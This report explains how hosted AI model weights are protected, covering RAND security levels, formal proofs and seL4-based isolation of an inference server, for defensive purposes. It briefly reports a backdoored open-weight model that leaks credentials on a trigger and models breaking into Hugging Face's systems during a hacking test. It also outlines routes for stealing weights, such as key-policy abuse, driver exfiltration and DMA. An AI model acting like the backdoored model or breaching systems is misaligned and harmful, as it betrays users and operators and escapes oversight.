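# Security architectures for protecting hosted AI systems from intrusion and tampering

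## What a hosted AI system consists of and what a security proof can say

A hosted AI system is a model that runs on servers in a data centre and that users reach over a network, through a chat application or a programming interface (API). The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and compatible software can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring and restrictions. Someone who can change the weights, or the software that runs them, controls what the model does for everyone else.

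Engineers have proposed different kinds of protection against this. Some rely on mathematical proofs about software, such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel, or the engine Amazon Web Services uses to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Others build the protection into the processor, or decrypt the weights only inside hardware that can attest which code it has loaded. The most demanding designs isolate a whole building. Comparing them requires knowing where the weights are at each moment, who the attacker is, and what a proof about software does and does not establish.

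### One request, from prompt to reply

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. A request passes through the access and computing zones. Before the model can process it, the weights must be loaded from the storage zone, where they are kept as files, normally encrypted. When a server starts up, its software fetches the files and obtains a decryption key from a key management service, a hardened system that stores keys and controls who may use them. The software then decrypts the weights, typically in the host computer's memory, and copies them to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic.

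A user's prompt travels over an encrypted connection to a gateway in the access zone, which checks the user's identity, enforces usage limits, filters some content, often logs the request, and forwards it to a server that has the model loaded. An ordinary processor (CPU) on that server runs the inference engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang. The engine splits the prompt into numbered word fragments called tokens and batches it with other users' requests. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes how, with Nvidia's H100 chip, the CPU process handles the plaintext prompt, the tokenisation and the weights, and launches the programs that the GPU executes. The CPU process reaches the GPU through the operating system and the GPU's driver.

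The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory holds the weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The chip often has to read both to produce one token, as Guo and Tomlinson note, so the weights stay in that memory for as long as the model is in service. Because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, operators split them across many accelerators, and intermediate results cross the links between the chips. Finally, the engine turns the output tokens back into text, and the reply leaves through the gateway.

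The weights cannot currently stay encrypted throughout inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference consists of operations such as matrix multiplication, which need direct access to the values of the inputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted numbers, is not yet fast enough at this scale. The inputs and weights must therefore exist as plaintext at some point, and their security depends in practice on who can access them then.

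| Place | State of the weights | Who can reach that place |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted files | Storage administrators of the operator and the cloud provider |
| Key management service | Decryption key only | Administrators who can change its access policy |
| Host memory | Plaintext while loading, sometimes longer | Inference engine, operating system, hypervisor, and whoever controls them |
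| Accelerator memory | Plaintext as long as the model is loaded | Inference engine through the driver; the accelerator's firmware |
| Reply | Absent, but the text depends on them | User |

The user has the narrowest access and can only send prompts and receive replies. The operator, the company that runs the service, controls the engine and usually the keys, so its engineers can access the plaintext unless another mechanism stops them. A cloud provider that rents out the machines runs the hypervisor, the software that isolates virtual machines sharing one computer. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a company that sells hosted models, states that the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless confidential computing prevents it. Protecting the CPU alone is not enough, because prompts, weights and intermediate values also pass through GPU memory, as Cohere's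 *Confidential Computing Primer* points out. The chip maker has no account on any of these machines, but it designed the accelerator and signs the firmware that the chip accepts. A flaw or deliberate backdoor in either would lie beneath everything the operator installs.

Encryption in storage does not protect model weights from an attacker who can grant themselves access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that encrypts them, edits the key's policy to grant themselves access, and asks the key service to decrypt the weights. The whole management zone poses the same danger, because its administrative interfaces can duplicate or reconfigure a running machine.

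### Theft, alteration and interruption

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attacker can violate. Confidentiality means that nobody obtains the weights without permission. Integrity means that nobody alters the weights or the code without permission. Availability means that the service keeps responding to requests.

Meta's language model LLaMA is the standard example of lost confidentiality. Its weights leaked onto the internet in 2023, and the leak could not be undone. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

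On integrity, Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Using a public dataset and one rented GPU, its researchers hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they ran the altered model inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials as soon as a trigger appeared. The experiment used public weights, but an attacker who can write to an operator's storage zone could plant the same kind of file there. Monitoring the model's behaviour is a poor defence because the backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears. Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check the file's cryptographic signature before they test anything.

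An attacker can disrupt a service's availability using only prompts. Guo and Tomlinson describe adversaries who craft inputs that need unusually heavy computation and flood the service with them until it slows down or stops. The damage ends when the flood stops or the operator filters it out. An operator can also replace altered weights once somebody notices the change, but cannot undo the theft of weights, which partly explains why most of the published work on securing AI models starts from theft.

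### RAND's five Security Levels

The common vocabulary for that work comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, and defines a Security Level for each class, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions, which are the source of the figures in the following table.

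| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers acting on opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
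| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND defines a system at SL1 or SL3 as one that can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that a system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

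To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. Experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then put each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the method it blocks. The chance of success can vary widely between attackers. In its announcement of the report, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and a top state attacker more than 80 per cent.

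Each security level adds to the requirements of the one below it. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, and every key is kept in a key management system. SL3 restricts even authorised staff to software interfaces that make copying hard, and adds a programme against insider threats. SL4 requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing where available. At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, and the benchmark includes formal verification of key hardware components. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

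These are expert judgements. The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest. RAND records opinions ranging from SL3 measures already being enough against every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state operation. The levels measure only protection against theft. RAND acknowledged that integrity and availability are important but left them out, so an SL4 rating by itself does not show whether somebody has tampered with the model.

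In 2024 RAND presented the levels as benchmarks and stressed that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, proposes 262 specific controls against 31 attack vectors rated as highly feasible. It adapts the controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls (Special Publication 800-53). RAND's goal was for a company to be able to introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. The list gives an auditor something to check, which a broad description of SL3 does not. The 2024 report called SL5, the top level, currently impossible, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 facilities for inference today with proven technologies if they accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

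Attackers also changed during 2026, because AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. RAND defines its classes by the people, months and dollars an operation takes. A model that does the work of several specialists reduces all three, so a group with an SL3-sized budget may now mount something closer to an SL4 operation. Defenders can use the same tools, and RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) urges them to do so in an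 organised way, drawing on the findings of programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. As flaws become easier to find, defenders have a more urgent need to know how much of the system has to be free of them.

### The trusted computing base

Engineers call that part the trusted computing base. It includes everything that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. "Trusted" means only that the property depends on it, whether or not there is good reason to trust it.

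The trusted computing base depends on the security property. For "no outsider obtains the weights", the trusted computing base of the ordinary deployment above includes the inference engine, the driver, the operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware of the server and of the accelerator, the chips themselves, the key management service with its policies, and every administrator who can edit those policies. One exploitable mistake in any of them can be enough to expose the weights. For "the service keeps answering", the trusted computing base also includes power and cooling.

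A designer can take components out of the base, or can find better reasons to rely on the ones that remain. Confidential computing does the former, for instance by making the cloud provider's hypervisor unable to read a protected region of memory. Formal verification does the latter, with a machine-checked proof that a component meets a precise description. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had experts rank what the field most needs. By importance, confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. (Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell security services, which the paper discloses.)

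### A proof small enough to check by hand

Verified systems run to thousands of lines of code, but the structure of the argument fits on a page. Imagine a computer with two programs, Vault and Guest. Vault owns one secret bit, *w*, standing in for the weights. Guest owns one bit, *g*. A marker *t* records whose turn it is, V or G. The machine follows two rules:

- On Vault's turn, *w* becomes 1 − *w*, and the turn passes to Guest.
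- On Guest's turn, *g* becomes 1 − *g*, and the turn passes to Vault.

Guest can read *g* and *t*. The property to prove is noninterference: what one party holds or does cannot change what another party observes. Here it means that Guest's readings never depend on *w*. The machine has only eight states, which form four pairs that look identical to Guest and differ in the secret. Writing each state as (*w*, *g*, *t*), every pair moves as follows:

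| Guest reads now | Next state if *w* = 0 | Next state if *w* = 1 | Guest reads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0, *t* = V | (1, 0, G) | (0, 0, G) | 0, G in both |
| *g* = 1, *t* = V | (1, 1, G) | (0, 1, G) | 1, G in both |
| *g* = 0, *t* = G | (0, 1, V) | (1, 1, V) | 1, V in both |
| *g* = 1, *t* = G | (0, 0, V) | (1, 0, V) | 0, V in both |

In every row, two states that look alike to Guest lead to two states that also look alike. In symbols, where obs(*s*) is what Guest reads in state *s*, the table shows that obs(*s*) = obs(*s*′) implies obs(step(*s*)) = obs(step(*s*′)). By induction, two such states lead to states that look alike to Guest after any number of steps, which completes the proof. If Guest's rule were instead "*g* becomes *w*", the third row would fail, because Guest would then read 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

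Reasoning about security directly in C or machine code is hard, so designers of real systems first write a specification, a precise statement of what the system may do. They then prove refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. A loose specification for the toy machine above could require that Vault and Guest alternate turns, that only *w* may change on Vault's turn, and that only *g* may change on Guest's turn, with the changeable bit free to take either value. The machine refines this specification because inverting a bit gives it one of the two allowed values.

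An implementation that refines a specification keeps its integrity guarantees, but not necessarily its confidentiality. The specification forbids Guest to change *w*, so no machine that refines it will let Guest change *w*. But a machine with the leaky rule "*g* becomes *w*" also refines the specification, because the rule gives *g* one of its two permitted values. The two properties differ because an integrity violation can be found in a single run, while finding a leak requires comparing two runs with different secrets. A confidentiality proof therefore has to rule out such loose choices or show separately that refinement preserves noninterference. A system described as "proved correct" may have a proof of one property but not the other.

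### If the assumptions hold, then the property holds

The hand check relied on some things that the table does not show. Three of them matter:

- A1: the hardware carries out the two rules exactly.
- A2: nothing else writes to *w*, *g* or *t*.
- A3: Guest can read *g* and *t*, and nothing else.

The full theorem is that if A1, A2 and A3 hold, Guest's readings never depend on *w*. Suppose that inverting a 1 takes the hardware slightly longer than inverting a 0, and that Guest has a clock. Guest can then work out *w* from the delay before its turn. The proof is still valid for its model of the machine, which does not include time, but it does not apply to a Guest with a clock because A3 is then false.

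The same thing happens with real systems. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) discuss row-hammer, an attack in which repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in cells nearby. A formal model normally assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer violates that assumption, the counterpart of A2, but the theorem remains valid. They conclude that a proof is a deductive statement about a model, whereas the security of a deployed machine is an empirical claim that no proof can establish by itself.

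With a security proof, the people who assess a system can stop searching the verified code for departures from its specification and focus on the proof's assumptions, which are a much shorter list. Reading the specification still takes work. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Non-experts often ignore the assumptions altogether. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found some 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 next to words like "unhackable" or "bug free".

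Strict noninterference between the weights and the user would make a hosted model unusable, since every useful reply depends on the weights. Designers can instead aim for noninterference except through permitted flows, meaning that one user's prompts do not influence another user's replies, and the weights influence only the replies. This property does not limit how much an attacker can reconstruct from a large number of permitted replies. Even a flawless isolation proof would therefore not rule out model extraction or distillation, two ways of imitating a model from its outputs that RAND lists among its 38 attack vectors.

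seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' assumptions, which include the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and the code that starts the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, the same gap as Guest's clock. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since it completed the functional-correctness proof in 2009, and small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The proofs also assume that devices able to access memory without going through the CPU are absent or do not misbehave. This assumption bears directly on AI servers because accelerators are such devices.

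## seL4: a verified kernel built on capabilities

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, with direct access to all memory and devices. An attacker who can run code in that mode controls the machine, including any model weights in its memory. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) puts Linux's privileged code at about 20 million lines, including the file systems, network protocols and device drivers. Gernot Heiser's research group in Sydney built seL4 to run as little code as possible in privileged mode.

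seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It provides threads, separate address spaces, a way for one program to call or signal another, access to interrupts, and little else. File systems, network protocols and drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, each in its own address space. If an attacker takes over the file system, the kernel restricts them to what the file system could reach. In 2018, Heiser's group reviewed known Linux vulnerabilities rated critical and concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29 per cent of them and made another 55 per cent less than critical, leaving about one in six as severe as before. The estimate concerns a hypothetical redesign of Linux, and the group builds microkernels.

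The kernel's small size also makes a proof practical. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the effort of verifying a program grows roughly with the square of the length of its specification, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. For a specification of length *n*, splitting the program into *k* equal, independent modules could in theory reduce the work from *n*² to *n*²/*k*. A minimal kernel gains little from this because its functions depend heavily on one another. The programs around it can gain more because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them, which lets engineers verify each one separately. Early trials suggest that automated tools can handle components of a few hundred lines.

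### The confused deputy

Linux and Windows decide whether to allow an operation by checking which user is running the program. A Linux file has one set of permissions for its owner, one for a group of users and one for everyone else, which is a simple form of access-control list. Any program a user starts can normally open every file that the user can open.

This goes wrong when a program has more permissions than the person it works for. Heiser gives the example of a compiler that writes its output to a file the user names and also adds an entry to a system-wide log. Ordinary users may not write to the log, so the administrator gives the compiler higher permissions than its users have. A malicious user, Alice, runs the compiler and names the system's password file as the output file. The operating system lets the compiler overwrite the passwords because the compiler has permission to write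 to that file. The compiler is a "confused deputy" because it follows Alice's instructions using its own permissions, and the operating system cannot detect that the instructions and the permissions come from different sources.

A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. In a capability system, Alice gives the compiler a capability to write to the output file instead of a file name. The compiler uses that capability to write the output and a separate one of its own to write the log. Alice has no capability for the password file, so she cannot give the compiler one that would let it damage that file.

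The same mistake is easy to make in an inference server. Suppose a service loads whichever model file a request names, using its own permission to read the whole disk. Anyone who can send it requests can then try naming a file of keys. Heiser says access-control lists cannot solve this problem. Programmers can work around individual cases, for instance by having the compiler check each file name against Alice's permissions, but then the compiler and every other program that works for several users become part of the trusted computing base.

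### How the kernel stores, uses and withdraws capabilities

seL4 keeps capabilities in tables called CNodes, in memory that only the kernel can write to. A program refers to a capability by its position in these tables and never handles the capability itself. Making up a number does not help an attacker, because the number can only point to an entry the program already has. (CHERI, which a later section covers, enforces capabilities in the processor instead.)

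Every system call in seL4 invokes a capability. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone trace one call through the kernel in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. A thread requests a "send" on the capability at hexadecimal position FA10. The kernel looks up the thread's top-level CNode, a table of capabilities, where entry FA leads to another CNode. Entry 10 in that second table holds a capability to an endpoint, the kernel object through which programs exchange messages. The kernel delivers the message only after checking that this capability includes the right to send.

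A program can copy a capability to another program, with the same rights or fewer. In the model used by Elkaduwe and colleagues, if *S* has rights α over an object *Y* and a capability to *X* that includes the right Grant, then *S* can give *X* a capability to *Y* with any rights β ⊆ α. For example, if *S* can read and write a buffer, it can give *X* read access alone. Nobody can add rights to an existing capability, because capabilities never change once created.

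The kernel also records which capability came from which in a capability derivation tree. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes everything derived from it, including copies that have passed through several programs. This can take a long time, so the kernel works in small steps and handles waiting interrupts in between.

Capabilities also control memory. At start-up the kernel sets aside a fixed amount for itself and gives the first program capabilities to all the rest, as "untyped" memory. A program that wants a new thread or page table must supply its own untyped memory, which the kernel converts to the required type. The new objects may not overlap, and the memory must not already contain objects from an earlier conversion. Since the kernel never allocates memory on its own, one program cannot stop the others by exhausting the kernel's memory.

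These rules make it possible to determine, from which programs hold which capabilities now, whether a certain program can ever obtain a certain right. Elkaduwe and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that an algorithm can always decide this in their model of seL4, and that the kernel's mechanisms are enough to keep subsystems isolated. A capability can only move where a Grant right allows it to. If the initial set-up contains no such route between two subsystems, none can appear later.

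### An inference server in four components

Suppose an engineer splits an inference server into a network front end, a weight loader, an inference engine and an accelerator driver. The components exchange data through shared memory buffers, and each can signal the next when data is ready. The example leaves out two further components, the disk driver and the client for the key management service. None of the capabilities in the table includes the Grant right.

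| Component | Capabilities it holds | No capability for |
|---|---|---|
| Network front end | Control the network card; write to the request buffer; read the reply buffer | Weights, decryption key, accelerator |
| Weight loader | Read the encrypted weight files; call the key client; write to the weight buffer | Network card, prompts, replies, accelerator |
| Inference engine | Read the request buffer; write to the reply buffer; write to the command buffer; read the result buffer | Weight buffer, decryption key, network card, accelerator's control registers |
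| Accelerator driver | Read the weight buffer; read the command buffer; write to the result buffer; control the accelerator | Decryption key, network card, request and reply buffers |

The network front end is the most exposed component, because it processes whatever arrives from the internet. An attacker who takes it over can read and alter every prompt and reply that passes through. They cannot read the weights, since nothing in the front end's tables refers to the weight buffer. To get further, they have to use the request buffer to exploit a flaw in how the engine handles requests.

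An attacker could compromise the weight loader with a malformed weight file and obtain the decryption key and the plaintext weights. Isolation would slow the theft, because the loader has no network connection to send them over. It would not protect the model's integrity, because the attacker could still load altered weights and so control what the model does for every user. The attacker could even train the altered model to leak information in its replies, which isolation would not block because the weights are supposed to influence the replies.

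An attacker who takes over the inference engine can read all users' prompts and write any reply. The engine cannot read the weight buffer, but it sends commands to the driver, and on an ordinary server those commands can include arbitrary programs for the accelerator. The attacker can therefore order the accelerator to copy the weights from its own memory into the result buffer, then send them out in pieces as replies. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the driver uses its own authority over the accelerator to carry out someone else's request. seL4 cannot prevent this, since each step uses a capability that the component legitimately holds. The driver would have to reject everything except a fixed list of approved programs, and confidentiality would then depend on the driver being correct.

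The accelerator driver handles the weights directly and controls the chip that runs the model. An attacker who compromises the driver can copy the weights, change them, or falsify the results. To get the weights out, the attacker must still either compromise the engine or hide the weights in results that the engine will pass on.

If all four components ran on Linux, one exploitable flaw in the kernel would give the attacker everything. The split forces the attacker to work through several interfaces, but two of the four components still have the plaintext weights and a third can probably request them. Capabilities make it easy to add another barrier through interposition. The engine gets a capability to a small monitor instead of access to the reply buffer, and the monitor checks the length and rate of replies before passing them on. The monitor is simple enough to verify, unlike the engine.

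### From the specification to the machine code

All of this depends on the kernel enforcing its own rules. The proof that it does so consists of several refinement steps, which Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) set out in *Microkernel Construction*, a university lecture. At the top is the abstract specification, about 7,500 lines of mathematical logic that describe what each system call does. Below it is an executable specification, derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, then the C code, and finally the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. Writing *B* for the set of possible behaviours, the whole chain says:

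*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(executable specification) ⊆ *B*(abstract specification)

The chain of proofs rules out buffer overflows, invalid pointer use and code injection in the kernel, all common ways to attack an operating system.

The steps down to the C code were proved with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. Heiser puts the initial effort at 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools. It produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, partly because they now cover more properties and processors. The developers accept a change to the verified code only if it comes with working proofs. Heiser says verification cost no more than traditional high-assurance development, which provides no such guarantee. He still considers the cost justified only for software that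 many systems can reuse.

The last step deals with the compiler, which could contain mistakes or a deliberate backdoor. The seL4 team checked the compiler's output rather than verifying the compiler itself. An automatic tool translates both the C code and the finished binary into the same intermediate language and splits them into small pieces, and automated provers check that the pieces match. A compiler error that changed the kernel's behaviour would make the check fail. The tool also catches cases where the compiler treats C differently from the proof, which is a danger because parts of the language are ambiguous.

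### What the security theorems say

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure, because the specification could allow one program to read another's memory. The seL4 team therefore proved separately that the specification enforces security properties. According to Heiser, these proofs combine with the refinement proof so that they also hold for the implementation, and seL4 therefore avoids the gap between refinement and confidentiality illustrated by the two-program machine in the previous section.

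Under the integrity theorem, a component cannot change anything it has no authority to write to. If running component *A* takes the system from state *s* to *s*′, and *A* has no authority to write to object *x*, then *s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*). In the inference server, the front end can change the request buffer, but not the weight buffer or the engine's code.

Confidentiality is a form of noninterference. It applies between "domains", groups of components that the kernel runs in time slots set in advance. Let *s* and *t* be two states that look the same to domain *D* and to every domain that may send information to *D*. Then:

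obs<sub>*D*</sub>(step(*s*)) = obs<sub>*D*</sub>(step(*t*))

This is the same property as in the two-program machine, except that it allows for permitted flows. The seL4 project stresses that it holds between domains, not between arbitrary threads. To benefit from it, the engineer would have to put the four components in separate domains and give each domain a share of the processor's time even when it has no work to do.

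Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the weights take no route through the kernel's memory other than the permitted flows from the loader to the driver, the engine and the front end. The weights can still leave the inference server through those flows, and how much of them does depends on the driver and the engine, which nobody has verified.

seL4 also has an availability property, which means that one program cannot prevent another's authorised use of resources. This property covers memory but not yet processor time. A newer version of seL4, called MCS, uses capabilities to control processor time too. For example, it can limit a driver to 3 microseconds in every 10, however busy the driver is.

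### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. The following table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent results from its *seL4 News* and, for the binary proofs, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A dash means these sources list no completed proof.

| Configuration | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correct |
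|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |
| Arm, 64-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, MCS version | Yes | – | – | – |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes | – | – | – |

Hypervisor mode lets seL4 run complete virtual machines, such as Linux guests. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification work, completed the correctness proof for the MCS version on RISC-V in 2026, then finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in the second half of that year.

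Many GPU servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 has the weakest set of proofs. The verified x86 configuration also excludes hypervisor mode, so an operator who wants to run a Linux virtual machine there must use unverified kernel code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) discloses that a flaw in this code let programs crash the kernel on x86 machines with virtualisation and went unfixed from version 4 to version 13. A 64-bit Arm server would be a better starting point.

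A second obstacle for every processor in the table is that the proofs assume the kernel runs on a single core, while server processors have dozens. seL4 can run on several cores without a proof, using a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. Reusch and colleagues point out that this severely limits performance on large machines. The alternative is a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel verification project to end in the third quarter of 2028.

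### What the proofs take for granted

The correctness of about 1,200 lines of boot code is assumed, not proved, as is that of the assembly code that manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations. The seL4 project also cautions that its treatment of virtual memory may be incomplete. The team proved that the conditions it identified for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally hold, but the proof checker cannot confirm that the team identified every necessary condition.

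In 2026, defects turned up in these places. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, describes a missing check in the cache management code on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough capabilities could use it to crash the whole system, even in verified configurations, and the Foundation rated it critical. Another defect, which also affected verified Arm configurations, let one guest operating system overwrite a register value that another was about to read. On unverified x86 systems, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run code of their choice inside the kernel. Version 17 fixed more problems in code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. None of these defects contradicts a theorem, but they show that an attacker can break a system with a verified kernel through the few parts that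 the proof leaves out, and that outside reviewers now know to check those parts.

The initial distribution of capabilities is a different sort of assumption, because whoever builds the system chooses it. If an engineer accidentally gives the front end access to the weight buffer, seL4 will allow that access. Checking the distribution by hand is unrealistic, since even a simple system can contain hundreds or thousands of kernel objects. Developers can instead describe the components and their connections in a short file, from which a tool called the Microkit generates a complete list of capabilities in capDL, a formal language. A start-up program then creates the objects and distributes the capabilities as listed. On one 32-bit Arm configuration, the verified properties include this start-up step. Heiser's white paper, last revised in January 2025, describes the proofs for the Microkit route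 as incomplete.

### Devices that bypass the processor

A program's memory accesses pass through the processor's memory management unit, which seL4 controls, but devices can bypass it. A network card or GPU usually copies data to and from main memory by itself, which is known as direct memory access (DMA). The driver writes a memory address into one of the device's registers, and the device starts copying. If the driver supplies the kernel's address, the device will overwrite the kernel, even though the driver has no capability for that memory.

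In the inference server, this would undo the whole separation. An attacker who controlled the accelerator driver could have the accelerator read the decryption key from the loader's memory or replace the front end's code. An attacker who controlled the front end could use the network card to read the plaintext weights from the weight buffer. The seL4 proofs assume that such behaviour does not occur. According to the seL4 project, they carry over to a system with DMA only if someone verifies the drivers of the devices that use it.

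Verifying a GPU driver is not realistic at present, so the practical option is to restrict what devices can access with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU). It sits between the devices and main memory and uses its own tables to control which addresses each device may access. An engineer would configure it so that the accelerator can reach only the weight, command and result buffers, and the network card only its own packet buffers. The hardware would then block access to any other address, even if the driver or the device's firmware were malicious.

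The IOMMU must therefore work correctly, and so must the software that fills in its tables. None of seL4's verified configurations covers this. If an inference server ran on seL4, the kernel's proof would cover what programs can do, but the mechanism controlling what the accelerator can do would be unverified. That would still be an improvement, because the unverified part is far smaller than Linux, but the operator could not truthfully say that the separation between the components is proven.

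### Isolating a driver that needs the weights

Heiser's group has shown that drivers can be much simpler than they usually are. For LionsOS, an operating system the group builds on seL4, a second-year student wrote a driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines. The Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. GPU drivers are much larger, and writing one requires knowledge of the chip that mainly the manufacturer has. For such devices, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside its own virtual machine, with an IOMMU to confine the device. Heiser argues that such a driver cannot compromise the rest of the system, but he advises against using one for a safety-critical device, because the driver still depends on all of the Linux code around it.

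Confining an untrusted driver to a virtual machine is an acceptable compromise in most systems, because the driver handles nothing valuable. In a payment terminal, for example, the graphics driver draws the screen, and the card details can stay elsewhere. In an inference server, however, the driver moves the weights into the accelerator. The virtual machine protects the rest of the system from the driver, but it doesn't protect the weights, which are what an attacker wants most.

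Isolation still has some value here. It keeps the decryption key away from the driver, so an attacker who breaks into the driver gets the weights of the model in use, but not a key that might also decrypt other files. It also protects the encryption keys for users' connections. And it denies the driver a network connection, so the attacker must send terabytes of weights out through the engine and the front end, past any monitor on the way. These benefits matter against an outsider who has found a single flaw, but less against a state agency that knows of flaws in several components, and hardly at all if the attacker only wants to alter the model's output. To protect the weights from the driver, the loader would have to encrypt them so that only the accelerator can read them, which is one aim of confidential computing.

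### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known practical test of seL4 comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter whose mission computer ran Linux. Heiser describes how the project team converted it in stages:

1. They put the entire Linux system into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but gave them a working system to take apart.
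2. They moved the camera software, which they trusted least, into a second Linux virtual machine, and turned the network software into a separate component running directly on seL4.
3. They moved the remaining critical functions and the GPS software into components of their own and removed the original virtual machine. Only the camera software still ran on Linux.

DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack the computer, and they broke into the original system easily. In the final version, they could take over the camera's virtual machine but could not affect anything outside it. The team was confident enough to demonstrate an attack during a flight. In 2021, DARPA invited visitors at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to take over a drone that ran seL4, and none succeeded.

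The helicopter test is good evidence that seL4 can contain an attacker who already controls a complete Linux system, and that engineers can convert an existing product one piece at a time. It does not show how much of the improvement came from seL4, since the team also redesigned the software around it. Heiser, who created seL4 and worked with the project, does not say how many testers there were or how long they had. A failed attack is also weak evidence of what a larger or better-funded team could do.

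The result transfers only partly to a GPU server. The helicopter's defense succeeded if attackers in the camera's virtual machine could not interfere with the flight, and losing the camera was acceptable. In an inference server, the equivalent component is the virtual machine with the GPU driver, and an attacker confined there already has the weights. The test measured whether attackers could break out and take control, but a model's operator also needs to know how much data they could get out through the permitted channels.

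### Where seL4 runs today

Most published uses of seL4 are in vehicles and other embedded systems. The Chinese manufacturer NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024, and the company MEP uses it for communication between aircraft and the ground. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include work on satellites, a throwable reconnaissance robot, military ground vehicles and several projects of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. None of these serves a large AI model. There may be unannounced attempts, but no known deployment shows how fast or secure large-model inference on seL4 would be.

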